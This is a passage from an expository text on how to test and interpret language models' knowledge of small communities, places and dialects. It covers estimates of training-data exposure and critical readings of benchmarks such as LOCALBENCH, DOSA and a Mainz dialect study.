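A model can also act as the judge. In *Assessing Common Ground through Language-based Cultural Consensus*, Domanski, Rudinger and colleagues tested whether people and models could recognise sports experts from a short sample of speech. Visitors to a language museum in Washington had rated their own knowledge of sports and then spent 30 to 60 seconds explaining what sports are. The researchers used transcripts from 27 experts and 47 novices. In each of 42 trials, a respondent read one transcript from an expert, one from a novice and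 a third from either group, then decided which of the first two speakers the third more closely resembled.

GPT-4 was right 58% of the time, the 64 people 54%, and GPT-3.5 50%, which is what guessing would give. Both models were June 2023 versions, so this is an early result. GPT-4 and the people tended to succeed on the same trials. People who knew more about sports were no better at the task.

Domanski and colleagues report that GPT-4 and the people did significantly better than chance, but 42 trials are a small sample of possible conversations. A score of 58% on 42 new ones would have a standard error of nearly 8 percentage points, so GPT-4's advantage over guessing might disappear. The paper also gives conflicting accounts of which speakers were easier to place. According to the abstract, people and GPT-4 did better with experts, but according to the results section, GPT-4 did better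 with novices and people did equally well with both.

The task gave speakers little chance to show what they knew. An expert can explain what sports are without mentioning anything a novice wouldn't know, and "sports" covers many separate communities. A judgment that is right 58% of the time multiplies the odds by only about 1.4. Asking someone about the offside rule would probably reveal more than listening to them talk about sports in general.

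### Writing questions for a model

Members themselves are the best source of new questions. A tester could ask each one privately what newcomers get wrong, what a building used to be, or what everyone knows to avoid. When people in the localness study explained what being local meant to them, one mentioned knowing which way to walk around the square at the farmers' market and when to arrive to get donuts before they sell out. Another mentioned remembering things that are no longer there. Such details are useful because people rarely write them down, but other members still need to confirm that they agree on the answer.

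The tester has to decide who counts as a member before measuring an insider pass rate. Locals in the study tended to define localness by taking part in the community, while non-locals put more weight on birthplace and length of residence. Someone who moved to an island five years ago and now runs the village hall would be an insider by the locals' definition but not by the non-locals'.

The next step is to try the questions on a fair number of people from a neighbouring community. If 4 out of 20 neighbours answer a question correctly, their true pass rate could be anywhere from about 8% to 42%. If 90% of insiders answer it correctly, a correct answer might then multiply the odds that someone is an insider by anywhere from about 2 to 11. Some of the questions that look best will have done well by luck, so the tester should retest them on new people before relying on them.

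Testers should let some of the outsiders use a search engine. If this raises their pass rate from .2 to .95, the question still separates residents from people who rely on memory, but a model could easily have read the answer. Where the training data can be searched, the tester can check whether the answer is in it. It makes sense to keep some questions whose answers can be found by searching and report their scores separately. A model that answers only those questions probably knows little about the island beyond its written record.

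The wrong options in a multiple-choice question need as much care as the right one. If a question describes a beach covered in rotting seaweed and the options are Stinky Bay, Golden Sands, Paradise Beach and Sunset Cove, anyone can answer it. To find better options, the tester can ask outsiders to guess the name without seeing any options, then use their most common wrong guesses. Outsiders may then choose the right answer less than 25% of the time, the rate expected if they guessed evenly among four options. The question then separates insiders from outsiders better, but the usual correction for guessing no longer works. An open question avoids this problem if the name isn't too easy to guess.

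A test made only of questions that outsiders fail leaves out the local knowledge that outsiders share. Residents of Benbecula, for example, share much of their local knowledge with people on South Uist. A model could do badly on such a test and still know a good deal about Benbecula, so the tester should also include some ordinary local questions and report the results on those separately.

The tester should keep the questions and answers off the public web and publish only a few examples along with the pass rates. Members may prefer this too. The tester should never put the answers in a prompt, and should check whether the company running the model can train on prompts. Secrecy makes it harder for other researchers to check the work, but the tester can let them inspect the full set privately.

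Questions become less useful as more people see them. The tester should replace them after use with new ones from members, but can keep the old set for comparison. If residents and neighbours find the two sets equally difficult, but a new model correctly answers 70% of the old questions and only 40% of the new ones, the old answers have probably leaked into its training data.

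## Estimating how much a model read about a community

Answering 40% of a fresh set of questions about Benbecula would be a poor result for a model trained on ten thousand pages about the island, but a remarkable one for a model trained on only a few dozen. Anyone who says a model knows things it was "barely trained on" therefore needs a measure of exposure as well as a score.

The number of people in a community is a poor proxy for how much a model read about it, because communities differ greatly in how much they write. A hobby forum with 1,300 members can produce more public text in a month than an island of 1,300 people does in years. A dialect with 200,000 speakers may hardly appear online if its speakers all write in the standard language. *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora* (Li, Goel and colleagues, 2024) notes that some cultures appear more often than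 others in training data, regardless of how prevalent they are in the world.

### Counting documents that mention the subject and the answer

The usual way to measure a model's exposure to a single fact is to count the training documents that mention both its subject and its answer. For the question "Where was Dante born?", Kandpal and colleagues counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence. They used an entity linker, a program that identifies which person or place a name refers to, so that "Dante" and "Dante Alighieri" count as the same person.

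Many of these documents don't state the fact. When Kandpal and colleagues checked one document for each of 300 questions, 33% contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant. At that rate, about four out of 12 counted documents would state the fact. When the count is this small, a tester can read every document.

Counting mentions of the subject alone is easier but doesn't work for rare facts. Among questions with fewer than five joint mentions, the number of documents about the subject did not correlate with accuracy. The amount of text about Benbecula therefore doesn't reliably show whether a model has read about Stinky Bay.

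BLOOM, a 2022 model with 176 billion parameters and the largest in the study, answered 25% of trivia questions correctly when its training data had about ten relevant documents, and over 55% when there were 10,000. To test whether the documents caused the difference, Kandpal and colleagues trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the relevant documents for some of the questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many documents. Both versions did badly on questions with few, so the experiment provides good evidence about common facts but little about rare ones.

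Kandpal and colleagues also discarded every question with a count of zero, because the entity linker had probably made a mistake. That makes sense for trivia, but zero may well be the true count for local knowledge.

### Newer and larger models

*Head-to-Tail* (2023) reports the same pattern for GPT-4 and Llama 2, which were less accurate on obscure subjects than on popular ones. Kandpal and colleagues estimated that a model like BLOOM would need over 10¹⁸ parameters to match people on questions with fewer than 100 relevant training documents. Far smaller models now answer many questions about rare facts correctly, although researchers have tested them on different questions.

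Across 93 open models, Li found that each tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 percentage points to accuracy on the obscure questions described earlier. Newer models did no better than older ones of the same size. However, Li sorted the questions by which models could answer them, so the results don't show how many documents it takes to learn a fact.

Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, counted documents. They tested 32 models on 1,094 facts about which sources disagree, taken from web pages that a quality filter had rejected. Kimi K3, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 gave no documented answer, or included a wrong one, on only 2 to 3% of the questions. OLMo 3 7B, a much smaller model, did so on 57%. But even Kimi K3, the best of them, gave every documented answer only 52% of the time.

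Models failed less often when the more common answer had more supporting documents, and they were more likely to give both answers when the rarer one did. Places often have a local name as well as an official one, so this suggests counting the documents that use the local name, not just those about the place.

These facts are still much better documented than most local knowledge. One of them is Mother Teresa's date of birth, and Pan and colleagues kept only answers they could confirm in authoritative sources such as Wikipedia. Calderon and colleagues also used Wikipedia, and found that Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of facts from the least-visited pages and 99.5% from the most-visited, though it often failed to retrieve the rarer ones. The facts in both studies are easier cases than a nickname that appears in two forum posts.

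### Searching open training data

Searching for the exact words works better for beach nicknames than using entity linkers, which recognise only things listed in a database. Infini-gram, a search tool for very large collections of text, sorts every position in the collection alphabetically by the text that starts there, so all the occurrences of "Stinky Bay" are next to each other. The program finds the first and last, and calculates the count from their places in the list.

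*Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a compressed version that covers 46 terabytes of text, including three 2025 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. It can count a short phrase such as "Stinky Bay" in under half a second and retrieve the documents that contain it. Anyone can use it through a web page.

To exclude the Stinky Bay in Cornwall, a tester could use Infini-gram to search for documents that contain "Stinky Bay" and either "Benbecula" or "Poll na Crann". Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, used the tool to count mentions of 2,000 people, places and other subjects, under all their names, in the 7.4 trillion tokens (words and pieces of words) used to train OLMo 3.

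The same index can be used to predict the next word by copying. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the method finds the longest run of preceding words that occurs in the collection and checks which words followed it there. If a phrase occurs four times and "Bay" follows it three times, the predicted probability of "Bay" is 75%. This helps the tester estimate what a model could answer by repeating its training data.

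*OLMoTrace* starts from the model's answer and finds the longest stretches that appear word for word in the training data. It keeps those with the most unusual wording and retrieves up to ten documents for each. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) report that this takes about 4.5 seconds for a typical answer, even with 4.6 trillion tokens to search. They warn that a match doesn't show that the document caused the answer. A short phrase can match by coincidence, and the search will miss a source that the model has paraphrased.

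### Tracing cultural answers to documents

Li, Goel and colleagues tried to identify which documents could have led a model to associate something with a culture. They asked OLMo-7B what a neighbour from each of 110 cultures was probably eating or wearing, 300 times per culture for each topic. Their method, MEMOED, then searched the training data for each food or garment the model named.

MEMOED counts a document as evidence linking an item to a culture if the two appear within 2,048 tokens of each other and the document mentions that culture at least as often as all the others combined. If it mentions the culture less often, but at least half as often as the others combined, the culture and the item must be within two sentences of each other. If 1,000 documents mention biryani and 300 of them count as evidence for India, India's score is 0.3. MEMOED normally treats an item as memorised for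 a culture if that culture's score is at least 2.6 standard deviations above the average for all the cultures for which the model named the item.

By this measure, the model had memorised 46% of the different foods and 26% of the different clothes it named. But on average, memorised items made up only about 4% of its answers about food and under 1% of those about clothing. Most answers were generic, such as chicken or jeans. The model had memorised no clothing for 65 of the 110 cultures. Cultures that appeared in more documents tended to have more memorised items, with correlations of .67 for food and .54 for clothing.

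The cutoff is a problem for small communities. If the model names an item for only six or seven cultures, none of them can score 2.6 standard deviations above the average, even if all the evidence points to one, because the maximum with seven cultures is about 2.4. An item that belongs equally to two cultures can pass only if the model names it for at least 16 cultures. A tester who adapted the method to islands could therefore miss a word that Benbecula shares with South Uist.

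### Estimating exposure for closed models

When a commercial model's training data is secret, testers can count relevant documents in open collections and assume that the secret data is similar. Kandpal and colleagues found some support for this assumption when they ranked trivia questions by the number of relevant documents in each of five collections. The rankings correlated at between .87 and .97. The agreement is probably weaker for local facts, since a fact may appear on only one web page, which some collections may lack.

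Wikipedia page views are easier to obtain but much less reliable. Mozafari and colleagues found that page views correlated with mentions in OLMo's training data at .76 overall, but at only .10 among the rarest subjects and −.02 among the rarest places. The overall figure makes page views look more reliable than they are, because the study compared only the 200 most-mentioned and 200 least-mentioned subjects of each type. A measure that put every subject in the correct half but ordered each half at random would score .75.

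Another option is to ask a model which of two subjects is better known. OLMo 3.1 32B's choices correlated with exposure at .31 among the rarest subjects, which is better than page views but still weak. It would also be circular to explain what a model knows about a subject by the model's own judgment of how well known the subject is.

A tester with access to a model's probabilities can instead measure the probability it assigns to the words of a name. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) reports that the correlation between this measure and page views averaged .70 across 22 models. But a name made of ordinary words may get a high probability even if the model's training data never mentions the place.

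Dialect adds further errors. An exact search undercounts words with several spellings, such as the Scots "cannae" or "canna". It also overcounts words like "messages", which can mean groceries in Scots but nearly always has its standard meaning. The tester can ask members how they would spell each word in a text message, add up the counts for all the spellings, and read a sample of the results. If 12 of 200 sampled uses of a word have the local meaning, about 6% of all its uses do.

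For words that people say but never write down, a count of zero may be correct. But the tester will also get zero if the word appears only in a podcast transcript or local newsletter that the company used for training but the open collections lack. Reporting "not found in these collections" is therefore safer than reporting "not in the training data". Pan and colleagues also point out that companies often repeat material they consider high-quality, such as Wikipedia, during training, so a model may have seen one word more often than another with the same count.

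### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and colleagues' lower bound on errors connects exposure to accuracy. It depends on the *singleton rate*, the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data divided by the total number of statements in it.

Suppose the training data contains 100 statements that each give a beach's nickname. Fifteen famous beaches account for 70 of them, and another 30 beaches appear once each. The singleton rate is 30% (30 of the 100 statements), even though two-thirds of the beaches (30 of 45) appear only once.

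The argument builds on Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. If 30% of the statements so far are about beaches that appear only once, then roughly 30% of future statements will be about beaches that haven't appeared at all. A model could memorise all 100 statements and still know nothing about those beaches. If it gives nicknames for them anyway, and the nicknames follow no pattern, nearly all of those answers will be wrong.

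The theorem says that, with at least 99% probability,

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*W* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

Here *s* is the singleton rate, *N* is the number of statements, and *W* is the number of possible wrong answers to a question (the smallest such number, if questions differ). The last term, δ, measures how far the model is from being calibrated. A calibrated model assigns probabilities that match how often things occur in the training data.

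The theorem makes several assumptions:

- Each question has one correct answer, chosen at random and unrelated to the answers to other questions.
- There is only one way to write each answer.
- The training data contains no errors.
- The test asks about each subject as often, on average, as the training data mentions it.

The bound is useful only if δ is small, which Kalai and colleagues expect of a base model, one that has only been pretrained. Later training can increase δ. A model that has learned to say "I don't know" may make far fewer errors because it is no longer calibrated in this sense. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), an earlier version of the argument, didn't allow for such answers.

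The theorem's lower bound on the error rate depends heavily on the number of statements. For a perfectly calibrated model with a singleton rate of 30% and 999 possible wrong answers, the bound is 28% with 100 million statements and 18% with one million. With the 100 statements about beaches, it is far below zero. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing for a single island, though Turing's reasoning still gives a rough estimate.

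Real nicknames also don't fit the theorem's assumptions. Some are easy to guess, which reduces errors, while mistakes and variant spellings in the training data probably increase them. A test that asks about every beach once will include a larger share of obscure beaches than the theorem assumes, so a model may do worse on it than we would expect from the singleton rate.

### Plotting competence against exposure

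Once each question has a document count, the tester can group the questions by count and calculate D for each group. Each group should cover a tenfold range of counts, because accuracy tends to rise with each tenfold increase in documents (by about ten percentage points in BLOOM's case). Questions with a count of zero need their own group. The tester should do the same for a control set, such as questions about a well-documented town. The following figures are invented.

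| Documents stating the fact | D on control questions | D on island questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | .05 | .25 |
| 1–9 | .20 | .25 |
| 10–99 | .45 | .30 |
| 100 or more | .75 | no questions |

Part of the island's lower overall score would come from lower exposure, since it has no questions in the top group. But the model also does worse on the island when each fact has 10 to 99 documents, which exposure doesn't explain. Perhaps the documents are harder to learn from, or the model has the knowledge but can't retrieve it. The score of .25 at zero exposure suggests that the search missed some documents or that the model can guess some of the names.

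These comparisons need many questions. Kandpal and colleagues left out groups with fewer than 500. A tester with fewer questions can fit one curve to all of them:

ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)] = *a* + *b* log₁₀(*n* + 1) + *cg*

In this equation, *p* is the probability of a correct answer, *n* is the document count, and *g* is 1 for island questions and 0 for control questions. The tester estimates *a*, *b* and *c* from the answers. If *c* is close to zero, exposure accounts for the gap between the island and the control set. This version works best with open questions, which are hard to get right by luck. Random errors in the counts will usually make exposure look less important than it is.

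### Telling recall from inference

A model can also give the right answer without having read it. For example, a model that has read hardly any Scots can guess from its knowledge of English that "hoose" means "house", so a correct translation isn't evidence that the model learned the word from people who use it.

Words that look like standard ones but mean something else are a better test. A model that guesses from standard English will get "the messages" wrong, so the answer "groceries" is good evidence that it has read about the Scottish usage. Words that don't obviously resemble a standard word, such as "oxter" for "armpit", are also hard to guess.

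To estimate how much guessing contributes, the tester can give the same words to English speakers who don't know the dialect. If they get a share *G* right and the model gets a share *T* right, the share that the model recalls is roughly

(*T* − *G*)/(1 − *G*)

For example, if the model scores 70% and the outsiders 40%, the model recalls about half the words. This assumes that the model guesses as well as the outsiders, but it may guess better because it has read related languages. The tester can check this by inventing words that follow the dialect's usual sound changes, such as "bloose" for "blouse", and making sure that a corpus search finds no examples. If the model understands these words, it must be inferring their meanings.

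Asking for a second detail also helps rule out lucky guesses. Li asked models for a computer scientist's research field along with a paper, colleague or institution, and gave only half credit for the field alone because it is easier to guess. A local test could ask for a beach's nickname and its location on the island.

Calderon and colleagues also classed an answer as "inference without encoding" if the model couldn't supply the fact even when given the passage leading up to it, but answered correctly when it had time to reason. With extra time, models designed to reason correctly answered 40 to 65% of the questions they had initially missed about facts they had stored, but only 5 to 20% of those about facts they hadn't. This approach is harder to apply to dialect, because many words have no suitable passage and a model may need no extra time to connect "hoose" with "house".

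## What tests of place knowledge found

The main tests of place knowledge cover US counties, city neighbourhoods and the regions of India and France. All of these places have more people than Benbecula, and far more has been written about them. Scores range from under 10% to over 75%. Much of that spread comes from who wrote the questions and how strictly the testers marked the answers.

### A test of 526 American counties

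*LOCALBENCH*, Gao and colleagues' benchmark of US counties, includes 6,120 questions based on official statistics. These cover 34 indicators, such as the number of ballots cast in 2020, for each of 180 counties, split equally among urban, suburban and rural. Half of these questions ask for a number and half ask how two counties compare. Another 4,000 questions come from local Reddit forums between January 2024 and March 2025, and 4,662 from local news articles of 2020 and 2021.

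After o3 drafted the news and forum questions, a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, checked each one against nine criteria, such as whether it was really about the county. The researchers had trained this checker on 473 examples that people had labelled. Questions that failed went back to o3 with an explanation, up to three times, and about 95% passed in the end.

Gao and colleagues then tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025, two of them both with and without web search. A numerical answer counted as correct if it was within 2% of the official figure. GPT-4o-mini marked the other answers against reference answers, and its marks matched those of human markers on 96% of a sample of 200.

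| Model | Non-numerical questions | Numerical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 56.8% | 12.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.5% | 12.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 47.0% | 6.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43.2% | 7.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39.7% | 7.1% |
| GPT-4.1 with search | 35.6% | 15.5% |
| GPT-4o | 32.8% | 6.2% |
| Qwen3 235B | 27.3% | 6.6% |

GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 have the same numerical score, but GPT-4.1 answered every question while GPT-4o answered only 40% of them. GPT-4o was therefore right on about 16% of the questions it answered. A user would probably prefer GPT-4o's behaviour, but it doesn't raise the score.

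The numerical scores may also be based on fewer questions than the benchmark's size suggests. Every score and answer rate in that part of the paper's results matches a whole number of answers out of 226, after rounding, which would be very unlikely if the models had answered all 3,060 numerical questions. With 226 questions, the gap between 15.5% and 12.8% is only six answers.

### What web search changed

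In tests by Gao and colleagues, search raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on non-numerical questions from 52.5% to 56.8%, a gain of 4.3 percentage points. They state a gain of 13.6 points, but that is the difference between Gemini 2.5 Pro with search and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model, without it. The same error probably explains the 5.3-point gain they state for numerical questions, where Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 12.8% both with and without search.

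The results support the claim that search made GPT-4.1 worse on non-numerical questions, where its score fell by 11.4 points. With search, it declined to answer about 7% of them. Even if it would have got all of those right without search, the refusals would leave more than 4 points of the drop unexplained, so search must also have replaced some right answers with wrong ones. Gao and colleagues note that search engines index small local outlets and forum threads poorly. A search may therefore return a page about a similar event in another county, and a model that answers from that page will do worse than one that answers from memory.

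Newer models have the same trouble with restaurants. Chen, Weng and Moro (2026), in *Large language models create an uneven informational layer over cities*, asked five models for places to eat in 304 neighbourhoods of Boston, New York, Chicago, Houston and San Francisco. They sent nearly a million queries on behalf of invented users who differed in age, income and other traits, and looked up each suggestion in a database of real venues. On average, 31% of the suggestions matched no local venue in it. The rate fell from 35.2% for GPT-4o-mini to 24.3% for the newer GPT-6 Luna, and from 31.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 23.5% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Some unmatched places may be real ones that had closed or that the database lacked, but it is unlikely that a quarter of them are.

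Web search significantly reduced the rate at which GPT-6 Luna invented restaurants, but only in two of the five cities. The neighbourhoods where it often invented restaurants without search were mostly the same ones where it did so with search (the two sets of rates correlated at .88). Models also invented more restaurants in neighbourhoods with fewer visitors and fewer Yelp reviews. These findings make sense if the web contains little about these neighbourhoods for a search to find.

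When Chen and colleagues gave the models a list of 100 real restaurants and told them to pick ten, the models almost never invented any. For a question about a small place, a short list from a reliable source therefore seems much more useful than access to the whole web.

Chen and colleagues also measured the share of real restaurants that the models never recommended to any user. In the original test this was 94% of the restaurants in an average neighbourhood, and it was still above 90% for the two newest models. Even when given the list of 100, the models never picked 41.5% of the venues. These figures are good evidence of which businesses will get customers from AI, but they are a poor measure of what the models don't know, because a resident who has eaten everywhere in town will also keep recommending the same few places. To find out whether a model knows a particular restaurant, a tester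 has to ask about it by name.

### Whether a resident could pass

No residents took the *LOCALBENCH* test, so nobody knows whether 52.5% is better or worse than a local person would do.

The cropland figure is one of several official statistics that a resident would be unlikely to know. Others are the number of mining, quarrying and oil businesses without employees per 1,000 residents in 2018 and the percentage of the county's religious adherents who belong to the Southern Baptist Convention. Familiar subjects aren't much easier, because the margin for error is so small. If the median household income is $60,000, an answer of $62,000 is wrong.

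The news questions can be just as remote from daily life. Gao and colleagues illustrate their method with a question about the year (2005) in which a research programme began monitoring Sperry Glacier, in Glacier National Park. The question came from a news report in Missoula County, Montana, but the park is in other counties, so the question isn't about the outlet's own area. Another question, one of the samples that the researchers gave o3, asks which fungus linked to bird droppings caused a health scare in Honolulu. A doctor who knows nothing about Honolulu could make a good guess.

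*LOCALBENCH* as a whole is best understood as a test of how much published information about American counties a model can recall. Gemini 2.5 Pro may well outscore most residents on it and still lack knowledge that residents have, such as which car park floods.

Gao and colleagues go much further, concluding that the failures point to "fundamental architectural limitations rather than simple knowledge gaps". Their main evidence is that bigger models did no better. Among the Qwen3 models, the one with 14 billion parameters scored 27.5% on non-numerical questions, the two with about 30 billion scored 27.7% and 28.0%, and the one with 235 billion scored 27.3%. The largest is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each word, and the researchers suggest that this design does poorly on local detail. But the model that scored 28.0%, the highest of the four, has the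 same design, and all four scores are within one percentage point of each other.

The flat scores are surprising because larger open models did much better on Li's obscure questions. A model with 235 billion parameters should have easily beaten one with 14 billion. The Qwen3 models may have read little about these counties, in which case extra capacity would not have helped. Gao and colleagues didn't measure exposure, so they can't rule this out.

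Two of their other results also count against an architectural explanation. All the models they discuss are transformers, yet their scores without search range from 22.9% to 52.5%. Search also more than doubled GPT-4.1's numerical score without changing its architecture, as one would expect if the model had only lacked the figures. To show that the design was at fault, the researchers would have had to train models of different designs on the same text, or show that models fail on local facts that appear many times in their training data.

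### Objects that members chose

In *DOSA*, Seth, Ahuja and colleagues (2024) let members of regional subcultures in India decide what the test was about, and 260 people took part. The title page gives the number of subcultures as 19, but the data come from 18 states because collection failed in Madhya Pradesh.

The researchers first surveyed people in each state through Karya, a company that pays low-income Indians for digital work. Each person listed five "social artifacts" that mattered to their cultural identity and that a reasonable number of others from the state would know. The 267 answers included dishes, festivals, landmarks, textiles and dances.

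Six new people from each state then played a version of the party game Taboo in pairs. One player described an object from the list in up to five simple sentences, without using its name or a synonym, and the other had two guesses. The researchers asked for clues that most people from the state would agree with and that set the object apart from similar ones. This produced descriptions in the words local people use with each other, which can differ quite a lot from an encyclopaedia's. Seth and colleagues point out that nobody from the south of India would describe a dosa as "crepe-like", as Wikipedia did.

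After the game, the players suggested 348 more objects and described those too, which brought the total to 615.

Four models then did the guessing, given the same clues and the name of the state. Combining the published results for each state gives GPT-4 about 57% on the original 267 objects, Google's PaLM 2 about 51%, Llama 2 about 39% and Falcon, a small open model, about 7%. These models date from 2023, so the scores are out of date.

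GPT-4's scores ranged from 22% in Chhattisgarh to 75% in Kerala. Seth and colleagues connect low scores with poverty, which is plausible because less is probably written online about poorer states. The Chhattisgarh score comes from two right answers out of nine, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 6% to 55%. The samples are too small to rank the states.

When the models made errors, they tended to choose the more famous answer. For example, they confused the festivals Karwa Chauth and Teej, even when the prompt named the state and the clues described details of the right festival. Women fast for their husbands' long lives at both, but Karwa Chauth is a Punjabi festival that appears in many Bollywood films, while people celebrate Teej mainly in Uttar Pradesh and Rajasthan.

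All four models did much worse on the objects that players added after the game than on those from the survey. The players suggested a reason when they said that many of the survey objects, though important, were well known across India. The game reminded them of things so ordinary that they had never thought of them as specific to their state.

### Answers from residents of five Indian regions

In *Common to Whom?*, Madhusudan, More and colleagues (2026) took the answers from residents but wrote the 611 questions themselves, with help from GPT-4. The questions cover everyday customs, such as the most common gift for new parents. Five people from each of five regions of India answered every question, and an answer went into a region's answer key only if at least four of the five gave it. For 515 of the questions, at least one region reached this level of agreement, which yielded 1,630 pairs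 of question and region.

This is a simple consensus key, and a rough one with only five people. If 60% of a region's residents follow a custom, there is a 34% chance that at least four of the five will name it, so some entries describe customs that many people in the region don't share. If 80% follow it, there is still a 26% chance that it will be left out.

Eight models answered the 1,630 questions, each of which named the region. The table shows some of the results.

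| Model | Fully correct | Partly correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 20.9% | 61.3% | 17.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.6% | 67.6% | 13.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.1% | 75.3% | 10.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 13.4% | 75.3% | 11.3% |

The last column shows that the models were rarely wrong, but Madhusudan and colleagues emphasise the first column and conclude that models lack knowledge of the regions. Qwen3-VL had both the most fully correct answers and the most wrong ones, so the best model depends on which column is used. The researchers examined 100 of Claude Sonnet 4.5's partly correct answers and found that the only fault in 89 was unnecessary detail. For example, when asked which colour people in West India avoid, models gave the residents' answer, black on auspicious holidays, but added mourning periods, the new moon and particular days of the week.

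Where residents of East India and South India each had an agreed answer, the two answers matched 60% of the time, the lowest rate for any pair of regions. Someone who gave the East Indian answer to those questions about South India would therefore be exactly right 60% of the time. No model was fully correct on much more than a fifth of all the questions. It is hard to believe that the models know so much less about South India than a person who assumes it is like the east, so the strict marking must account for much of the gap.

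Other testers reward the detail for which these models lost marks. For *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026), people marked 1,415 open-ended answers about the culture of the Igbo, a people of south-eastern Nigeria. They scored each answer out of eight, on criteria that included accuracy and richness. The best of the eight models, Gemini 2.0 Flash, averaged 4.3. The markers gave accuracy and richness nearly the same scores, so richness rarely made up for inaccuracy.

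Madhusudan and colleagues also tried 79 multiple-choice questions that didn't name a region and offered answers from different regions. A model with no preference would have chosen each region's answer about 20% of the time. All eight models favoured Central India, at 25 to 29%, and North India, at 22 to 26%. The answers they chose less often were mostly from the east and west. This is perhaps the most worrying result for users, since most people who ask about a custom won't think to say which part of India they mean.

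### How the source of the questions affects the score

Writing questions from documents is the easiest way to cover many places. For *CARTE*, Almeida Carneiro, Xypolopoulos and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3 Flash write multiple-choice questions about the 13 regions of metropolitan France from documents in public archives, and kept 3,132 of them. Claude Opus 5 screened most of the questions, partly by checking whether the answer would stay the same if the question named another region. This is a sensible way to test whether a question is local, but it relies on a model's judgment of what is local.

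Volunteers reviewed about a quarter of the original questions and judged 7% of the answers incorrect. They also rechecked 190 questions that fewer than a tenth of 32 open models had answered correctly, and removed 41 of them, usually because sources conflicted or several answers were defensible. So when nearly every model fails a question about a place, the chance that the question is flawed may be about one in five. Such tests measure how well a model has learned what institutions write about a region, which could be quite different from what people there talk about.

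Experts can write questions that no document answers directly. OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* (2025) describes 2,278 questions in 12 languages by 261 Indian specialists, who also wrote the marking criteria. The specialists include a professor who studies the temples of Odisha and a chess grandmaster who coaches other top players. Most people in Odisha would presumably struggle with the professor's questions, so a model could fail them and still know everything an ordinary resident knows.

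OpenAI kept only the questions that a majority of its own strongest models had failed, so scores are low by design. According to Adda247, an Indian exam-preparation site, GPT-5 scored 34.9% at launch, Gemini 2.5 Pro 34.3% and GPT-4o 20.3%. These scores can show whether later models improve, but they don't mean that GPT-5 knows only a third of what there is to know about Indian culture. OpenAI also warns that the selection may put its own models at a disadvantage, which makes GPT-5's 0.6-point lead over Gemini impossible to interpret.

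Only members of a community can say which things matter to them, but *DOSA* shows that their answers depend heavily on how a tester asks. The first five things people list for a stranger tend to be ones that strangers have heard of. A tester who surveyed Benbecula by email might collect Stinky Bay and a few other names that are already in a gazetteer, and conclude that models know the island well. The names that would test a model may only come up after an hour of conversation between two residents.

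## What tests of dialect found

A model can guess many dialect words from the standard language, such as Scots "hoose" from "house". A dialect test therefore needs words and phrases that an outsider can't work out, which are mostly idioms and words that don't resemble standard ones.

### Why idioms test more than grammar

*Idiom Understanding as a Tool to Measure the Dialect Gap* (Beauchemin, Tremblay and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model can infer most of a dialect's grammar from the standard language, but that idioms come from the speakers' own history and culture. For example, a Quebecer who says "attache ta tuque avec de la broche" (fasten your woolly hat with wire) is telling you to brace yourself. In France, people would tell you to fasten your seatbelt.

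*QFrBLiMP* (Beauchemin, Veilleux and colleagues, 2025), a grammar test from the same university, has 1,761 pairs of sentences, one correct and one not. The pairs come from the language advice site of a Quebec government office, and many test rules such as the agreement of adjectives and past participles. The researchers note that syntax and plurals work similarly in Quebec and France, so a high score may show only that a model knows French.

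Models also pick up regular features quickly. *DialectLLM* (Oh, Vicinanza and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3 8B, a small open model, on artificial conversations in nine national varieties of English. Its accuracy in naming the variety rose from about 30% to about 90% on short test conversations, even though these were built around different words from the training conversations. The model had evidently learned spellings and constructions that recur whatever the subject. On real texts from six of the countries, its accuracy rose only from 38.9% to 58.3%, so part of the improvement was specific to the artificial conversations.

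### The dialect of Mainz

Carnival speeches in Meenzerisch, the dialect of the German city of Mainz, are broadcast on national television once a year, but the number of native speakers is falling. For *Meenz bleibt Meenz, but Large Language Models Do Not Speak Its Dialect*, Bui, Mager and colleagues (2026) scanned a 1966 dictionary of the dialect and extracted 2,351 words with their definitions in Standard German. They set aside 500 words for developing their methods and tested twelve open models on the other 1,851. The models first had to define each dialect word, then supply the word for each definition. The researchers used an English dictionary as the control set.

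| | Defining the word | Supplying the word |
|---|---|---|
| Mainz dialect, average | 4.24% | 0.56% |
| Mainz dialect, best model | 6.27% (Llama 3.3 70B) | 1.51% (GPT-OSS 120B) |
| English, average | 86.89% | 58.77% |

The dictionary includes *Schimmes* (hunger), *Schlobb* (a bow or knot) and *Bitzelwasser* (sparkling water). A German could make a fair guess at *Bitzelwasser* because it ends in *Wasser*, the standard word for water. But no pronunciation rule turns *Schimmes* into *Hunger*, the standard German word.

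This may be why help with the patterns made little difference. Llama 3.3 70B scored 6.27% on definitions without help, 9.24% when Bui and colleagues gave it 50 other dictionary entries with similar spellings, and 8.37% with a list of rules that another model had worked out from 250 entries. Neither the entries nor the rules significantly improved its ability to supply dialect words.

The English scores show that the method works when a model knows the words. Standard German would have been a closer control, since switching to English changes the language as well as the dialect, but using it probably wouldn't have eliminated the gap of more than 80 percentage points.

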